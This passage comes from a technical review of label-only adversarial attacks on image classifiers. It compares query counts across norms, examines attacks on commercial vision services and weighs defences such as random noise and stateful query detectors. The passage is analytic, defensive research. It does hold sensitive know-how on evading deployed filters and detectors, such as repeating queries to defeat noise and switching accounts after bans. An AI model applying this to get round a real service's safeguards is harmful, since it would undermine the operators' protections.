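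Comparing label-only attacks with white-box ones in the same norm doesn't support the claim either. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, Zhou and colleagues' attack changed nearly four times as many coordinates as the best white-box attack in their test. HopSkipJump's L2 distance was still 11 times the white-box average. These results don't prove that sparse attacks are easier, because the tests used different images and ratios in different norms aren't directly comparable. For example, changing a quarter as many coordinates by the same amount only halves the L2 norm.

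None of these experiments isolates the effect of the norm. A fair test would use the same model, images, goal, starting points and type of feedback for every norm. It would also set perturbation limits that are equally hard to reach, such as twice the smallest perturbation that strong white-box attacks find in each norm. GeoDA comes closest, but its sparse version works differently from the other two. There are good theoretical reasons to expect labels to help less in L0, but no like-for-like comparison has measured how many extra queries an L0 attack needs as a result.

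### How to read a curve of distance against queries

Papers often plot the median distance between the original and adversarial images against the number of queries. The curve shows both the distance an attack reaches with a fixed number of queries and the number of queries it needs to reach a fixed distance. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted L2 test on ImageNet, for example, HopSkipJump needed less than a quarter as many queries as the Boundary Attack to reach a distance of 2.71. The saving may differ at other distances.

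The curves usually flatten, even on a logarithmic distance scale, where equal vertical steps represent equal percentage reductions. Between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump needed an average of about 1,900 queries to halve its L2 distance, compared with about 10,300 between 5,000 and 20,000. The L∞ version slowed similarly, from about 2,300 queries per halving to about 11,700.

One reason is that no attack can get below the smallest adversarial distance. Another is that noise in the estimated normal does more harm late in an attack. Rahmati and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is proportional to 1/√N for N queries, so halving the bound takes four times as many queries.

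The ranking of attacks can change as the query budget grows. On ImageNet, SurFree outperformed QEBA after 500 queries because it spends no queries estimating the normal to the decision boundary, but it did worse than QEBA after 10,000. QEBA combines many of the model's answers into an estimate for each step, which becomes more useful once random directions rarely help.

The norm can also affect whether the ranking of two attacks changes as the number of queries grows. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet test, Opt-Attack was far ahead of the Boundary Attack in L2 after 5,000 queries but behind after 20,000. In L∞, the Boundary Attack was ahead at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

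A median also doesn't show how badly the attack does on the harder half of the images. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L∞ distance on a CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.023, below the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031, but the distance was still above that limit for about 30% of the images. Chen and colleagues therefore also plot the success rate against the size limit for several fixed query budgets, which shows how many images the attack still fails on.

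### Which norm fits which practical limit

An L∞ limit suits an attacker who must keep every pixel close to its original value. With this limit, it is also easy to check whether a perturbation will survive rounding to whole grey levels. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median untargeted L∞ distance is 0.007, which allows changes of nearly two grey levels. Its L2 perturbations after the same number of queries are small enough for rounding to remove much of them. L2 is better when the limit is on total distortion, for example when someone compares the image with the original by mean squared error.

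The L0 norm suits attackers who can change only a few parts of the input but can change them a lot. Croce and colleagues give malware detection and text as examples of tasks where the input imposes this limit.

An L0 limit is too loose for a sticker on a real object. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels changes 400 pixels, but an L0 limit of 400 would also allow 400 separate dots spread over the image. Sparse-RS has a separate version for patches, which searches for a position as well as colours. Another version changes only a frame two pixels wide around the edge, or 1,776 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. With a frame, the attacker knows before the first query which pixels to change and only has to find their colours.

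## What query counts measure, and how defences change them

Query counts for the same attack in the same norm can differ widely between papers. In Chen and Gu's ImageNet test, RayS needed a median of 296 queries on ResNet-50, but in the ADBA experiments, with the same perturbation limit, query budget and number of images, it needed 721. The counts for Inception-v3 are close (370 and 339), so the difference probably comes from the ResNet-50 model. Researchers have trained the ResNet-50 design in several ways, and the two experiments may have used different versions.

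An attack's query count depends on what the researchers count as a query and how they average the results. On a real service, it also depends on the defences.

### What goes into a count

An attack needs a starting point, and finding one takes queries that a paper may or may not count. Reza and colleagues used about 110 extra queries to choose a better starting image for a targeted attack. Leaving these out matters more when the budget is small, since they equal about 11% of 1,000 queries but less than 1% of 20,000.

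The precision of the binary search matters in a similar way. HopSkipJump's first five rounds on an ImageNet image take about 838 probes and 130 binary-search queries, or 26 per search. Using ten queries per search would reduce the 130 to 50, but each search would stop farther from the boundary, and the attack would then need longer probes.

Researchers also summarise their results in different ways. For example, an attack with a budget of 10,000 queries might succeed on four images after 100, 200, 300 and 2,400 queries and fail on a fifth.

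| Summary | Queries |
|---|---|
| Median of the successes | 250 |
| Median, counting the failure as 10,000 | 300 |
| Mean of the successes | 750 |
| Mean, counting the failure as 10,000 | 2,600 |

All four numbers describe the same attack. A few difficult images raise the mean query count sharply but barely affect the median. Leaving out failures favours attacks that succeed only on easy images.

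An attack counts as successful only if its perturbation is within the size limit. In the Triangle Attack experiments, a tighter limit cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 83% to 12.5%. The perturbation's size also depends on the model's robustness. In Rossi's CIFAR-10 test, HopSkipJump's perturbations were about five times as large on the robust network as on the ordinary one.

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 attacks on image classifiers that don't require access to the model's internals. Suya and colleagues criticise comparisons on easy tasks, where almost every attack succeeds and differences disappear. On Inception-v3, the first query of the score-based Square Attack, which contains only random noise, already fooled the model on about 35% of the images. Such images lower the average query count of any attack that starts with noise and reveal little about how well it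 searches. Suya and colleagues recommend that tests include targeted attacks, tighter limits on perturbation size and robust models.

### Rankings that changed

The main criticism in Suya and colleagues' review is that researchers often compare attackers who know different things. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the model, what the model returns, and how much relevant data the attacker has, and they also consider whether the attacker has surrogate models.

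One of their experiments shows how much this can change a ranking. ODS-RGF is a score-based attack that uses surrogate models to choose its search directions. In the paper that introduced it, ODS-RGF needed an average of 1,242 queries, while the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, needed 2,317.

Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They created adversarial images on the surrogates, tried them on the attacked model, and ran the Square Attack only where these failed. The average fell to 117 queries, about a tenth of ODS-RGF's. The combined attack succeeded on every image, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF. The original comparison therefore measured the value of having surrogates more than the quality of the search.

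A ranking of attacks can also depend on whether researchers measure queries or computing time. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with the label-only Bayesian attack in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often when few queries were allowed, but RayS did much better for the same computing time. The Bayesian attack's statistical model compares every query with every other, so its table grows from a million entries at 1,000 queries to 100 million at 10,000. An attacker who pays for each query might still prefer the Bayesian attack.

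### Tests on commercial services

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The researchers chose images with a clearly visible logo or face, reduced them to 100 × 100 pixels, and checked that the model identified them correctly. The attack succeeded if the model named a different brand or person, or none at all.

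The service returned confidence scores, but Brendel and colleagues gave the attack only the top name. They found the Clarifai models generally harder to attack than ImageNet models such as VGG-19. For a few images, the mean squared distance was around 10⁻⁷, equivalent to changing about 200 of the 30,000 coordinates by one grey level. For most images, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which corresponds to typical changes of 8 to 25 grey levels. The paper describes the noise as slightly noticeable in some images, although a change of 25 grey levels is usually easy to see. It shows five examples for each model but doesn't report a success rate or a query count.

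Brunner and colleagues later attacked Google Cloud Vision with the Biased Boundary Attack and reported convincing perturbations after "just a few hundred queries". The two tests show that label-only attacks could work on commercial models whose design and training data the attackers didn't know.

They don't show how vulnerable these services are today. The companies may have replaced their models, added noise to the answers or started monitoring queries. A few chosen images also can't establish a success rate. DPAttack's 2026 tests on four commercial services are more recent, but the attacks were all untargeted.

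Untargeted success can mean little on a service with many overlapping labels. Google's service uses tens of thousands of labels, according to Suya and colleagues. Changing the top label from "cat" to "kitten" would count as a success under a strict definition, even though the new answer is hardly wrong.

Services that return scores give attackers more information than these tests used, but researchers haven't yet made good use of it. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to targeted attacks on models that return only the top label and its score, but SignFlip, which uses only labels, did better at most query budgets.

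### Random answers

A defender can make individual answers unreliable. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes adding a little random noise to every image before the model classifies it. The attacker compares images that differ only slightly, so the noise can hide the effect of the attacker's change. The noise has to stay small because the defender usually can't tell attackers from ordinary users, who still need correct answers. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise inside the network instead. They report greater resistance to both score-based and decision-based attacks, with little loss of accuracy.

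An attacker can respond by sending the same image several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and there are only two possible outcomes, adversarial or not. With an odd number of repeats n, the probability that the majority is wrong is

Σ C(n, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2.

The table also shows what this means for a binary search with ten steps.

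| Repeats per step | Majority wrong | Queries for ten steps | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 11% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 30 | 33% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 50 | 55% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 70 | 71% |
| 13 | 0.7% | 130 | 93% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 210 | 99% |

Each query must be repeated at least 13 times to bring its error below 1%. The binary search then takes 13 times as many queries and still fails in about one case in 14.

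The actual number of queries could be higher because the error rate isn't constant. Far from the decision boundary, small noise rarely changes the label, so ordinary users hardly notice it. Close to the boundary, where decision-based attacks make most of their queries, the error rate approaches 50%. If a label is wrong 45% of the time, a majority vote needs about 540 repeats to bring the error below 1%. Repeating a query doesn't help if the defender always adds the same noise to the same image.

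Some parts of an attack, however, can tolerate unreliable individual labels. HopSkipJump averages the outcomes of many probes to estimate the boundary's normal. If 20% of the outcomes have the wrong sign, they cancel another 20%, so the useful part of the average shrinks to 60% while the random part stays the same. The attacker can make up for this with 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many probes, far fewer than repeating each probe 13 times would require.

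*PopSkipJump* (2021) introduced a decision-based attack designed for models with random answers. Its experiments compare the attack with earlier ones, with and without repeated queries, under several kinds of noise and against several published defences. They are meant to show that its performance, unlike that of the earlier attacks, depends little on the type or strength of the noise. Random answers therefore raise the number of queries, but the increase measured with one attack may not apply to another.

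### Recognising an attack from its queries

A defender can also look for signs of an attack in the queries. Most decision-based attacks send long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful detector stores information about earlier queries and compares each new query with the stored information.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first such detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The detector uses a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. For every new query, it measures the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same user. If this distance is below a threshold, the service can ban the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if users sent them in random order.

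They then ran targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The Boundary Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 14,720 queries, but it triggered 288 detections per image, or one every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries to compare against and can clear its records after each detection, so it caught the attack almost as early as its rule allowed.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, argue that catching an attack once isn't enough, because an attacker can continue from another account. They therefore also measure the share of an attack's queries that the defender recognises. In their tests, the 2019 detector recognised less than 2% of these queries, as one detection every 51 queries would produce.

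Blacklight computes a short fingerprint from parts of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of all users' queries, so changing accounts doesn't help an attacker. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. It recognised more than 90% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack. When the service rejected the recognised queries, the attacks' success rate fell to zero.

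Similar images can also come from harmless sources, such as a security camera that sends thousands of pictures of the same scene. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) compares Blacklight with the authors' own detector on a mixture of 5,000 photographs, 2,000 camera stills and the first 50 queries of each attack. Their detector first looks for similar images and then checks whether the model's scores for them are correlated over time. Each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend.

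Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Attack | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 28% | 73% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 21% | 68% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Boundary Attack, ImageNet | 83% / 49% | 42% / 0% | 98% / 9% |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 98% / 37% | 50% / 0% | 100% / 4% |

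Most of Blacklight's false alarms with the default settings came from the camera stills. Tuning removed the false alarms but let through many more attack queries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off mathematically and derive upper limits on the detection rate.

The false-alarm rates in the table are hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues define them in two ways, as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. For the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, a rate of 49% would mean that the detector flagged about 3,400 of the 7,000 harmless images under the first definition, or about 800 under the second if the mixture contained all 20 attacks. The second definition fits the table better, because the rates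 vary from attack to attack although the harmless images came from the same sources.

The researchers also shuffled the camera stills in this test, which removes any trend in the stills' scores and makes them easier to tell apart from an attack. But the new detector raised no false alarms in a separate test with 100 sequences of successive stills either.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem for a large service. At 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmless images a day would flag about 1,000 of them.

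In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an image encoder to recognise altered versions of the same picture. Across seven attacks, their detector had an average detection rate of 97% within three queries and 99% within five. Attackers who adapt to detectors have nevertheless weakened this type of defence.

More efficient attacks also give detectors fewer queries in which to identify them. The 2026 detector needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, but DPAttack, which neither paper tested, can succeed within ten.

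### Queries with different costs

When a detector bans accounts, an attacker has to pay for new accounts as well as queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner measure the attacker's cost by the number of banned accounts rather than the number of queries. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and a new account costs a dollar, the Boundary Attack in their experiment would cost about $15 in queries and $288 in accounts. Halving the number of queries without reducing the number of detections would save only about 2% of the total.

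The consequences of a query can also depend on the model's answer. A content filter might issue a warning whenever it recognises a prohibited image, but not when it accepts one. An attack with 20,000 queries would trigger 10,000 warnings if the filter recognised half of its images. A first pass of the Pointwise Attack over 150,528 changed coordinates would take more than seven times as many queries, but it would trigger only about 1,000 warnings if 1,000 of those coordinates were necessary to evade the filter.

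At the other extreme, an attacker may be able to make as many queries as they like. Suya and colleagues give the example of an encrypted model that runs on the attacker's own device, where no company charges for queries or monitors them. The attacker is then limited mainly by computing time, so the total number of queries is an incomplete measure of how difficult an attack is.

### Checking for hidden gradients

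Researchers can also easily make many queries to their own model. They use decision-based attacks to check whether a defence makes the model more robust, because some defences only make its gradients useless to an attacker.

Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network with all its scores divided by a constant, the temperature, and removes the division afterwards. If the temperature is 20 and the top two scores differ by 5 after the division, they differ by 100 once it is removed. The second class's probability then falls from about 0.007 to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the gradient of the usual loss function is almost zero.

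The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5% on distilled networks. Brendel and colleagues recount that it returned to almost 100% when attackers used the raw scores instead of the probabilities. The predicted label doesn't depend on the temperature, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest. The Boundary Attack uses only this label, so it still found small perturbations.

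An attacker with full access to a model can also run any label-only attack on it. So if a label-only attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one under the same size limit, the gradient-based result overestimates the model's robustness. RayS exposed this problem in three CIFAR-10 defences in 2020.

Label-only attacks can also reveal weaknesses unrelated to hidden gradients, such as the vulnerability to L2 perturbations that the Boundary Attack found in Madry's MNIST network.

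A failed label-only attack proves much less than a successful one, because it may have run out of queries, received random answers or become stuck, as the Boundary Attack probably did on binary ABS.
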